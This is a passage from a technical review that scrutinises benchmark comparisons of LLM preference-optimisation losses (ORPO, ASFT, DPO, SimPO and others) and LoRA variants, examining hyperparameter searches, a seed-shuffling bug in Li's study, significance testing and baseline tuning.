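The first term in each is the SFT loss, and $\lambda$ weights the preference part. Since $\sigma(o)=p$, the bracket in ASFT equals $\log p_w+\log(1-p_l)$. The preference part therefore already rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answer, and the SFT term rewards it again. ORPO's preference part is ASFT's with one added term.

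Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that the SFT term might be redundant. They dropped it, ran SFT as a separate stage beforehand, and later multiplied the log odds by a $\beta$. To test the first two changes they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using the preferred answers for SFT. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, as published | 14.8 | 14.5 |
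| SFT stage first, SFT term kept | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT stage first, SFT term dropped | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 in the same experiment, so the two changes together raised ORPO from far below DPO to level with it. Adding the SFT stage without removing the SFT term from the loss made both methods score lower than in their published form.

The search covered 24 combinations of learning rate, $\lambda$ and training length for the one-stage versions, and three learning rates for the two-stage versions. But one-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and highest $\lambda$ tested, so trying higher values might have narrowed the nine-point gap.

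A second experiment, with SFT on the larger UltraChat dataset, measured the effect of $\beta$. Tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. These gains were measured from a different SFT model, so they can't be added to the scores above. Some of the gain is also luck, because searching six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates gives 24 chances to score well, instead of the four available with $\beta$ fixed. If noise in the scores has a standard deviation of one point, the extra tries would add about 0.9 points by chance, which is a quarter of ORPO's gain and a ninth of ASFT's.

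### Is the modified method still ORPO?

ORPO as originally proposed needs neither a separate SFT stage nor a reference model. The modified version still needs no reference model, but it does need a separate SFT stage. Its loss drops the SFT term and adds a $\beta$, which makes it close to SimPO's loss with the margin set to zero and log odds in place of log probabilities. The two methods' similar scores are therefore unsurprising.

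A table with a single "ORPO" row would therefore confuse two questions: whether to use the published recipe, and whether log odds are a worse score than DPO's log ratio. The published recipe's 14.8 is well below DPO, but the 24.1 suggests that log odds are no worse than the log ratio. Gorbatovski and colleagues say they made the changes to allow a consistent comparison, not to propose new methods. That is reasonable, but a later paper that takes its ORPO baseline from them needs to specify which version it used. Meng and colleagues' ORPO baseline was also a hybrid, since they started it from an SFT model.

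Changing a baseline also raises the question of whether the other methods received similar improvements. ORPO and ASFT each gained a setting that their original versions lacked, but DPO kept its original form, without the division by answer length that other teams have found useful.

### The scores after tuning

The main comparison used the UltraChat SFT model and UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of numbers shows how many combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate each method's search covered, assuming a full grid. The next two columns show the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the mean of the three best.

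| | Combinations | Best | Mean of top three | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 18 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 7 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO (modified) | 24 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 36 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT (modified) | 24 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

The best scores of the four pairwise methods fall within 1.4 points of each other, and each has a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.8, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. ORPO comes first on its best run but last on the mean of its top three, so its first place depends on one lucky or unusually good setting. According to the introduction to the ICML version, the other methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO" after tuning. "Similarly" is fair for the pairwise methods, but DPO has the lowest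 score of the four on both benchmarks in the table.

The gap between the two groups is much larger. The pairwise methods average 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones, or 4.5 points more on the means of the top three. Every pairwise method scores higher than every pointwise method.

### How even the search was

The paper's main text says that each method was tuned over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, but its appendix lists exceptions. SimPO had only one learning rate on the 8B model, and DPO and IPO had three. The pointwise methods had 112 combinations in total and the pairwise methods had 67. The highest win rate in each search is also the score in the main table, so Gorbatovski and colleagues evidently chose settings on the test benchmark, which favours methods with larger searches. If the noise were one point, picking the best of NCA's 36 combinations would inflate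 its score by about 0.8 points more than picking the best of SimPO's seven. The uneven counts therefore favoured the pointwise methods, which still scored lower, and this makes the gap between the groups more convincing.

The ranges are a bigger concern than the counts. DPO and IPO did best at $10^{-6}$, the highest learning rate tried. Gorbatovski and colleagues skipped the lowest rate for both because scores got steadily worse as the rate fell. That trend was also a reason to try a rate above $10^{-6}$, but they did not. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate, $3\times10^{-7}$, so a lower one might have closed some of the gap.

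The search also provides good evidence that the 2024 SimPO comparison tested too narrow a range of $\beta$ for DPO. The smallest value in that comparison was 0.01, but in this search DPO did best at 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.005 on Mistral 7B. With $\beta$ at 0.003, DPO trailed SimPO by 0.8 points on the Llama model. The Llama version and test set-up differ from those of 2024, so these results don't show how much the narrow range lowered DPO's scores in the earlier comparison.

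Using the same $\beta$ for every method would have been far worse than any of these flaws, because the best values on the 8B model ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1 for SimPO, a factor of more than 3,000. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with several variants on 13 benchmarks, and Gorbatovski and colleagues complain that it kept $\beta$ fixed.

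### Where the gap between the groups appears

Much of the evidence for the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is new in the ICML version. It includes results on MT-Bench, rated by Kimi K2.5, a model that was not used to choose the settings. The four 8B models trained with pairwise methods scored 5.22 to 5.52, and the four trained with pointwise methods scored 4.96 to 5.16. On Mistral 7B, too, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks.

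A permutation test also measured how often a random split of the eight methods into two groups of four would produce a gap as large as the observed one. On the 8B model, the real split gave the largest gap of all 70 possible splits on every measure, so $p=1/70$, or 0.014, the lowest value the test can produce. The test treats the eight methods as independent, although several are closely related, and all four measures come from the same trained models. The results are therefore weaker evidence than four separate results at that level would be.

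Cleaner evidence comes from pairs of losses that use the same score and differ only in how they combine it. In one such pair, ORPO leads ASFT by 7.4 points. Two more pairs were built from the scores in two recent methods, AlphaPO and f-DPO, and tested on maths problems with Qwen2.5 models. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the pairwise version won by 2.4 points for AlphaPO and 0.9 for f-DPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it won by only 0.2 and 0.3.

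The gap is small or absent elsewhere. On Llama 3.2 3B, all eight methods scored between 10.3 and 11.4 on the length-controlled measure. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight won more than 90% of comparisons, leaving little room for differences to show. Even the 8B ranking depends on the SFT stage. With 3% of the SFT data and the settings tuned on the full set, ASFT overtook both ORPO and SimPO.

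The two versions of the paper explain this pattern differently. In the first, Gorbatovski and colleagues suggested that larger models exploit pairwise training better, which implies that the gap should keep growing with size. In the second, they argue that the gap appears only when a task is moderately hard for the model. Suppose the log odds of the preferred and rejected answers are 3 and 1, so the two are already in the right order. A pairwise loss pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12 in each direction. ASFT pushes the preferred score up with a force of 0.05 and the rejected one down with a force of 0.73, so it tends to lower the scores for the whole prompt. On this account, a pointwise method uses some of the model's capacity on such shifts. The gap does not appear on easy tasks because the model has capacity to spare, or on very hard ones because the model cannot make the shifts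 anyway.

In experiments with tiny networks, the gap opened as the networks grew and then closed again, which fits the second explanation. The evidence is weaker for the language models, because nobody measured difficulty separately from the scores. The explanations imply different results for models much larger than 14 billion parameters, which the paper does not test.

### Gradients as beta approaches zero

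The first version also contained a theoretical result that the ICML version leaves out. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Write $\Delta=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$ for the lead that training has given the preferred answer. For a single pair, the gradients of the DPO and IPO losses are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,[1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)]\,\nabla\Delta,\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=2\left(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)\nabla\Delta.$$

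As $\beta$ approaches zero, the first gradient tends to $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla\Delta$ and the second to $-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla\Delta$, so they differ enormously in size but point the same way. Gorbatovski and colleagues showed that the gradients of NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero also point the same way as DPO's, and that ASFT's points the same way as ORPO's. They included SimPO in the DPO group, but that holds only if both methods treat answer length alike. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and standard DPO sums them, so their gradient directions differ whenever the two answers have different lengths.

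With a small enough $\beta$ and comparable step sizes, methods in the same group should start out changing a model in much the same way, but they may not end up with the same score. This is because the best $\beta$ is small but not zero, and $\Delta$ grows during training. IPO did best at $\beta=0.001$, where its loss is lowest at a $\Delta$ of 500. If DPO reached that $\Delta$ at its own best $\beta$ of 0.003, the factor in square brackets would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, and the methods would no longer give pairs the same weight.

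The methods group differently by measured score than they do in the theory. The theory groups DPO with NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, which scored about 3.6 points lower than DPO, and ORPO with ASFT, which scored 7.4 points lower than ORPO.

Another theorem in the first version states that $\beta$ never changes the direction of ORPO's gradient. This is true for a single pair but not for a batch, because $\beta$ changes how much each pair contributes to the batch average. If the theorem held for batches, tuning $\beta$ would have made almost no difference, since the optimiser, Adam, largely cancels out the overall size of the gradient.

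### SimPO and DPO in other hands

Two teams tuned SimPO and DPO because they needed a training recipe. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents a family of open chat models built on Llama 3.1. Its developers tried several methods on an early SFT model that averaged 55.7 across their benchmarks:

| | Runs | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

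Length-normalised DPO, which divides each log ratio by answer length, was the only method to beat the SFT model, so the developers chose it and tuned it further. This was a sensible way to find a workable recipe, but the results are almost worthless as a ranking of the methods. Length-normalised DPO had six runs, and their mean score, 54.1, is below that of the single DPO run. Its best run made one pass over the data. The same settings with three passes scored 53.4, and the only DPO run also made three passes. Both SimPO runs left the model worse than it was before preference training, which is a sign of bad settings that two runs could hardly fix.

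Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tuned SimPO much more thoroughly in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which studies whether a model can learn from pairs in which both answers come from weaker models. They started from the Tulu 3 SFT model and tried 32 settings for SimPO, covering four learning rates, four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and two dataset sizes. For DPO, again in its length-normalised form, they tried four learning rates, two values of $\beta$ and four dataset sizes, which also makes 32 settings if they ran the full grid. The SFT model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, SimPO 62.4 and DPO 63.4.

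Most of DPO's one-point average lead over SimPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4. That benchmark accounts for 70% of the difference. On the other ten, DPO led by an average of 0.3 points, and SimPO was ahead on four. Seed selection may also have raised DPO's score. Geng and colleagues trained their best DPO set-up with five seeds and kept the best run, and the DPO score here probably comes from that run. The best of five seeds beats the average seed by about 1.2 standard deviations, so seed selection could explain the whole lead only if the eleven-benchmark average had a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 points across seeds.

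SimPO had its clearest wins in 2024 on AlpacaEval 2, so its loss there by nearly eight points is striking. But the version of DPO that beat it used SimPO's averaging over tokens, which the original 2023 version did not. The two results are also not fully independent, because Geng and colleagues took their starting model, benchmarks and default settings from Tulu 3.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher et al., 2025) made a broader comparison, covering 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs. DPO and IPO both finished in the leading group. Each algorithm had about 200 runs on average, and picking the best of 200 equally good settings inflates a score by about 2.7 standard deviations of noise.

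### PPO as the under-tuned baseline

Part of DPO's early reputation came from comparisons with a weak baseline. DPO was meant to replace Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that most RLHF systems used. PPO limits how far each update can move the model, and it has many more settings and details to get right than DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO beat DPO in all their tests after they rescaled PPO's training signal, enlarged its batches and let the reference model slowly follow the trained one. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models with both methods on the same preference data and also found that PPO did better, by up to 2.5 points in maths.

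The *Tulu 3* experiments show why PPO so often goes without careful tuning. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO, but the developers had trained its reward model only once and had not tuned it. They wrote that more tuning might well raise PPO's score. One PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while one DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine, so testing each extra PPO setting took about as much machine time as testing 14 DPO settings.

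## Twenty DPO variants run at fixed settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues used most of their computing time to find good settings for eight methods. In March 2026 Xiaoyi Li published a study that used most of its computing time for repeated runs instead. Li trained 20 variants, counting DPO itself as one, at fixed settings with five seeds each, and found that none of the other 19 was significantly better than DPO. Li advises practitioners to use plain DPO, and researchers to spend less effort on new loss functions.

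### Design and results

Li ran everything in OXRL, a framework that implements 51 training methods on shared code. All 20 methods started from the 1.5-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen2.5, which its developers had already trained to answer questions. Li trained it on synthetic preference pairs for GSM8K problems, in batches of eight prompts and with three passes over the data, then measured accuracy on the GSM8K test. These are some of the results:

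| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

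The starting model scored about 31%, so even SimPO improved it by seven points. After Li corrected for the number of comparisons, SimPO's deficit was the only significant difference in the table.

A second part of the study compared SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and three versions of a reinforcement learning method, at sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. From both parts, Li estimated that model size changes scores by about 50 points and the loss function by about 1 point. Li also reports that the ranking of methods changes from one test to another. Five of the 1.5B models had scores that spanned 19 points on GSM8K, but on MATH, which is harder, they scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. With 5,000 problems in MATH, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these results give little basis for ranking the methods.

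### The settings for SimPO

Li writes that every variant ran at its published default settings. But the appendix lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 2.0 or 2.5. The appendix also lists $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, where it is a common choice, but this value has a very different effect in SimPO.

Write $g$ for the gap between the average log probabilities per token of the two answers in a pair:

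$$g=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}.$$

SimPO's loss on that pair is then

$$-\log\sigma(\beta g-\gamma)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[g-\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right]\right).$$

The bracket is zero when $g=\gamma/\beta$. A pair with a smaller gap has a loss above $\log 2$, as if the model had ranked it wrongly, so $\gamma/\beta$ acts as the target gap. The four set-ups in the SimPO paper had targets of 0.12, 0.5, 0.56 and 0.8. Li's settings give a target of 5.

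With a gap of 0.8, the tokens of the preferred answer are, on a geometric average, 2.2 times as probable as those of the rejected one. With a gap of 5, they are 148 times as probable. Log probabilities cannot exceed zero, so a gap of 5 requires the rejected answer's average to fall below −5, a typical probability of less than 0.7% per token. A wrong solution to a school maths problem consists largely of ordinary words and correct arithmetic, so a model that gave all of it such low probabilities would probably have trouble writing correct solutions too.

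The second problem with the small $\beta$ is that pairs the model already ranks correctly keep almost their full weight. The loss pushes a pair apart with strength $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta g)$. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the published settings for Llama-3-Base, this strength falls by 94% as the gap $g$ grows from 0 to 2, so training soon shifts to other pairs. With Li's settings it falls by only 8%. The push is also weaker overall, but Adam largely compensates for that. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would remove the target gap, but the strength would still fall by only 10%, so the small $\beta$ is the more serious fault.

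Because SimPO also divides by answer length, using the same $\beta$ for SimPO and DPO does not treat them equally. In the SimPO code repository, the developers call hyperparameter tuning crucial and recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.25 and 0.4 times $\beta$. Li's $\gamma$ is five times $\beta$. The developers later raised their own $\beta$ to 10.

Li's other training settings were also more aggressive. Meng and colleagues used batches of 128 and one pass over the data. Li used batches of eight and three passes, which gives 48 times as many weight updates per training pair. Li's learning rate was $10^{-6}$, the highest that the SimPO developers suggest trying.

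AlphaPO finished second to last, just above SimPO. According to the oxRL documentation, AlphaPO generalises SimPO, so it may have run with similar settings. The documentation gives the location of the configuration files but no values for SimPO, so this criticism depends on the appendix being accurate.

SimPO may also lower maths accuracy at any setting. In Meng and colleagues' tests on Mistral-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy fell from 40.5% to 35.3% after SimPO, but only to 40.3% after DPO. Running SimPO five more times with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ would show how much of the 11.5-point deficit comes from the settings. At 14 minutes per run, that would take a little over an hour on one GPU.

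### Seeds that changed nothing

For much of the study, changing the seed had no effect. OXRL shuffled its training data with PyTorch's DistributedSampler but never passed it the run's seed, so the sampler always used its default seed of 0. Training started from fixed pretrained weights, so data order was the only source of randomness in SFT and preference training, and runs with different seeds were identical. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. The reinforcement learning runs still varied, presumably because the model samples new answers during training.

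Li found the bug, disclosed it, and trained the five other methods at 1.5B again with three working seeds:

| | Before the fix | Mean after the fix | Range after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 54.36 | 53.90–55.19 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 52.01–52.54 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 48.90–53.22 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 48.22–49.58 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 36.85–41.09 |

The order stayed the same, but for both DPO and SimPO the old score is higher than all three new ones. A reader who took three identical scores as a sign of stability would have overestimated DPO by two points and SimPO by nearly five.

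The repair used fewer seeds at 3B. Li lists two for DPO, with scores of 16.45 and 12.43, and one each for SFT, KTO and SimPO. The first DPO score and the SimPO score match the original ones to the last digit, so they probably come from the original runs. Li reports no repaired runs at 0.5B or 7B.

It is less clear whether the bug affected the comparison of 20 methods. Li writes that 12 of the 20 ended training with byte-identical losses across all five seeds and attributes this to the sampler. Yet the reported accuracy of every method varies across seeds, with spreads from 0.60 points for ORPO to 5.13 for AlphaPO. Li tested with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so identical models should give identical answers, as they did in the first set of runs.

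Even if the models sampled their answers at random during the test, contrary to this description, GSM8K is large enough that sampling would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, and only if every answer were a coin flip. Eighteen of the 20 methods have a larger standard deviation. At most eight of those had losses that varied, so at least ten had identical losses and still exceeded the limit. A few might exceed it by luck over five runs, but ten are very unlikely to.

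More likely, the losses and the accuracies come from different runs. SimPO's average of 38.23 is close to the 38.67 that Li measured after the fix and far from the earlier 43.44. Li may have repeated the 100 runs after the fix but kept the description of the old losses. In that case, the printed standard deviations are sound. Otherwise, the five scores for some methods are not from independent training runs, and significance tests on them are of little use.

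### How large a lead the test could detect

If the runs were independent, the next step is to ask whether five of them were enough. Li's p-values match Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both methods vary equally from run to run. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain its use for comparing training algorithms. For averages $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ over $N$ seeds each, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the test uses

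$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/N}},\qquad \nu=(N-1)\,\frac{(s_1^2+s_2^2)^2}{s_1^4+s_2^4}.$$

The statistic $t$ is the difference divided by its standard error. The degrees of freedom reflect how precisely the runs estimate that standard error, and when they are low, $t$ has to be larger to count as significant. ORPO's lead of 4.12 points has a standard error of 1.05, so $t$ is 3.9. The degrees of freedom are only 4.6 because nearly all the uncertainty comes from DPO's five runs. The p-value is 0.013, which means that a difference at least this large would occur 1.3% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

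That result is significant at the usual 5% level, but Li made 19 comparisons. If all 19 methods were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at that level would be 62%, so some correction was clearly needed. The Bonferroni correction lowers that chance by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/19$, or 0.0026. Colas and colleagues give an example of such a false positive, in which five seeds per algorithm produced a p-value of 0.031 for two algorithms that performed the same.

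The price of a stricter threshold is a higher risk of missing real differences. Take a typical standard deviation of 2.2 points for both methods. With five seeds each, the standard error of the difference is 1.39 points and there are eight degrees of freedom. To pass the corrected threshold, $t$ must reach 4.29, which corresponds to a measured lead of 6.0 points. The true lead must be larger still if the test is to succeed reliably. By the formula in Colas and colleagues' tutorial, the true lead that the test would detect 80% of the time is

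$$(4.29+0.89)\times 1.39 = 7.2 \text{ points},$$

where 0.89 is the value that a $t$ with eight degrees of freedom stays below 80% of the time.

Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. Li equates 1 point with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, which would require a standard deviation of 1.25 points, but DPO's was 2.27. With DPO's standard deviation and the corrected threshold, the chance of detecting a 1-point difference is below 1%, and raising it to 80% would take nearly 150 seeds per method. Even without the correction, five seeds per method would miss an effect of 0.8 standard deviations about four times in five.

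It is therefore unclear whether ORPO outperforms DPO. The corrected test's interval runs from 2.1 points below DPO to 10.4 points above it. Colas and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not show that two algorithms perform equally, because noise may hide a difference.

The 20 averages are evidence that the methods differ, even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest. If the other 18 methods were equally good, seed noise would give their averages a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but the actual standard deviation is 2.4. An analysis of variance gives a variance ratio of 5.1, which equally good methods would produce in far fewer than one table in 1,000. After subtracting the noise, the true differences have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, twice the effect that Li attributes to the loss function. The table is not enough to separate the effect of the losses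 from the effect of settings that suited some losses better than others.

ORPO and DPOP may have ranked at the top because their losses help keep the preferred answer probable. ORPO's loss contains an SFT term, and DPOP adds a penalty to keep the preferred answer from becoming less probable. Plain SFT scored 54.4% at this size, more than any of the 20 methods, which is consistent with this explanation. But CPO, which also has an SFT term, came only sixth, with 51.4%.

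A follow-up could test ORPO's lead over DPO with six new seeds for each method. A single comparison chosen in advance needs no Bonferroni correction, and this one would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points. The 12 runs would take less than four GPU-hours. The seeds must be new because ORPO's current lead is the largest of 19 and is probably partly due to luck.

### The reversal at 7B

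SimPO came last among the methods at 1.5B and first at 7B, which Li calls a complete inversion of the ranking. The appendix lists one set of values per method, so SimPO presumably had the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at both sizes, and a target gap of 5 evidently does not always produce poor results.

Li scored the 7B models in two ways. Strict scoring accepts a final answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible scoring extracts a number from the text even if the model didn't use that format.

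| | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | **84.99** |
| SimPO | 38.67 | **85.82** | 80.97 |

Li reports that under flexible scoring SimPO drops to fourth and DPO comes first, and suggests that methods without a reference model are better at learning the answer format. That would be an advantage, but a different one from solving more problems. At 1.5B, the choice of scoring made little difference, and SimPO was last either way.

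SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is 2.0 points. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seeds, so each score comes from a single run, and a lead of that size could easily be noise. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is too large to be noise, but SFT may have been under-tuned. It used the same learning rate as the other methods, $10^{-6}$, and improved the 7B model by only 0.6 points. Meng and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for SFT.

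Li also changed the training technique between the two sizes, using LoRA at 7B instead of updating all the weights. To test whether this caused the reversal, Li trained three methods at 3B with and without LoRA, again with single runs, and concluded that model size was responsible.

### The case for default settings

Li gives two reasons for not tuning each variant: practitioners usually run methods at their defaults, and 20 separate searches would cost too much.

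The first reason describes a legitimate experiment, since many people will run a method from a software library once and want to know what to expect. But the experiment then has to use the defaults those people would get. In torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, SimPO's default $\beta$ is 2.0. ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm* gives the same value for another library, along with a default $\gamma$ of 1.0, which makes the target gap 0.5. Li's 0.1 may have come from a third library, TRL, which implements SimPO inside its code for CPO, a method for which 0.1 is an ordinary value. Someone using TRL without reading the SimPO paper could well make the same choice, so Li's result is a fair warning about using SimPO that way, but it doesn't measure SimPO as published.

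A corrected significance test is also of little use to someone who will not tune anything. The correction guards against false discoveries, but this person has to choose some method regardless. ORPO's average is four points higher than DPO's and it needs no reference model, so its failure to reach $p=0.0026$ is no reason to prefer DPO. Li's recommendation of DPO treats the lack of proof for the alternatives as a reason to choose DPO.

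Cost would be a strong reason to skip a search over settings for large models, but the 100 runs at 1.5B took 30 GPU-hours. Trying 12 settings for each of the 20 methods, then retraining each winner with five new seeds, would take 340 runs and about 100 GPU-hours. At Li's estimate of $3 per GPU-hour, the training would cost roughly $300, compared with $705 for the entire study. Testing the models would add to that cost, and the search would also need a validation set.

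Li concedes that tuning could recover some of the gap, but considers it unlikely to change the conclusion, given that no variant won significantly and that the top one had an effect size above 2. An effect size above 2 is an estimate of a very large difference, which is a reason to run more seeds. With five seeds and 19 comparisons, the test would usually detect an effect only if it exceeded 3 standard deviations.

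## LoRA variants and the learning rate of the original method

SimPO probably came last in Li's comparison largely because of one poorly chosen value of β. The choice of learning rate can similarly distort comparisons involving LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. Dozens of papers propose improved versions of LoRA, and most compare their version with the original at a single learning rate. Lee and colleagues tuned the rate for plain LoRA and nine variants in a study presented at ICML 2026, and all of them reached nearly the same peak performance.

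### A frozen matrix and two thin ones

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every entry. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$. For an input $x$, the layer's output is

$$h = Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$. The developer chooses the rank $r$, which is usually small, and the scaling constant $\alpha$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the product $BA$ is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

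Lee and colleagues sort the variants into three groups:

- **Initialization.** These variants change the starting values of $A$ and $B$. PiSSA breaks $W$ into components ordered by size (a singular value decomposition), puts the $r$ largest into $BA$ and freezes the rest. MiLoRA uses the smallest components. OLoRA uses another decomposition of $W$, LoRA-GA takes its starting values from the gradient on some training data, and Init[AB] makes both matrices random.
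- **Architecture.** These variants change the formula. DoRA splits each column of the weight matrix into a length and a direction, trains the lengths directly and uses LoRA for the directions. GraLoRA cuts the matrix into a grid of blocks with an adapter for each, and RandLoRA trains only the scaling of fixed random matrices.
- **Optimization.** LoFT keeps the formula but updates $A$ and $B$ in turn, and corrects the optimiser's running averages so that each step resembles a step of full fine-tuning.

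### The published gains

In *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024), Llama 2 7B scored 53.1% on GSM8K after training with PiSSA and 42.3% with LoRA. Every method used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128.

*DoRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports consistent gains over LoRA. NVIDIA, where the method was developed, gives the gains as 1.0 to 4.4 points on commonsense questions, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues quote a much larger gain of 37.2%, which probably comes from a low rank at which plain LoRA did very badly.

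*LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a 40% gain over DoRA on the same kind of questions with Llama 7B at rank 4, a setting in which DoRA scored close to zero on some tasks. At rank 16, LoFT beat plain LoRA by 2.5 points on Llama 7B, 11.8 on Llama 2 7B and 0.7 on Llama 3 8B.

These baselines are unstable. Both NVIDIA and the LoFT team compared DoRA with plain LoRA on commonsense questions, and DoRA's lead in points came out very differently:

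| | NVIDIA | LoFT team, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | +2.9 | +11.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +4.4 | 0.0 |

The LoFT team's LoRA run on Llama 2 7B looks faulty, though the two teams may have used different ranks and settings. It scored 50.1% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and its average was five points below LoRA's average on the older Llama 7B. LoFT's 11.8-point lead over LoRA on Llama 2 7B is mostly due to that bad run, since LoFT led DoRA by only 0.8 points.

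### The audit of 64 papers

To find out how often such comparisons use a tuned baseline, Lee and colleagues collected 54 papers from major conferences and journals, six preprints with more than 40 citations, and four preprints from the preceding six months. Each paper had to aim to make fine-tuning more accurate or efficient, use plain LoRA as a baseline, and include experiments on decoder-only models. They excluded work with other goals, such as continual learning.

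They then checked whether each paper had tuned the plain LoRA baseline. They counted the learning rate or batch size as tuned if the paper tried at least three values, and the rank if it tried two. Trying these values on one combination of model and task was enough, but tuning only the paper's own method did not count.

By these rules, 46 of the 64 papers used a fixed learning rate, including the three that introduced PiSSA, DoRA and LoFT. Only one, on FourierFT, tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. About 40 compared several ranks, although the learning rate turned out to matter most.

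"Fixed" is slightly too strong for all 46 papers, because one of them, the LoRA-GA paper, tried two rates. Lee and colleagues also admit that some papers were hard to classify because the descriptions were incomplete or differed between versions, but they list their verdict on every paper so that readers can check it. Results from a fixed rate can still be correct, since that rate may happen to suit both methods.

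### The re-run

To test whether it usually does, Lee and colleagues trained four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters on maths, commonsense, code and instruction following. They tried four learning rates per order of magnitude, over roughly three orders of magnitude, and set the ranges so that each method's best rate fell inside. They built on the PiSSA team's code and kept most of its other settings, so any bias from those settings probably favours PiSSA.

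These are the gaps between the best and worst method at rank 128, once each had its best rate:

| | Methods | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, maths | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, maths | 5 | 1.81 |

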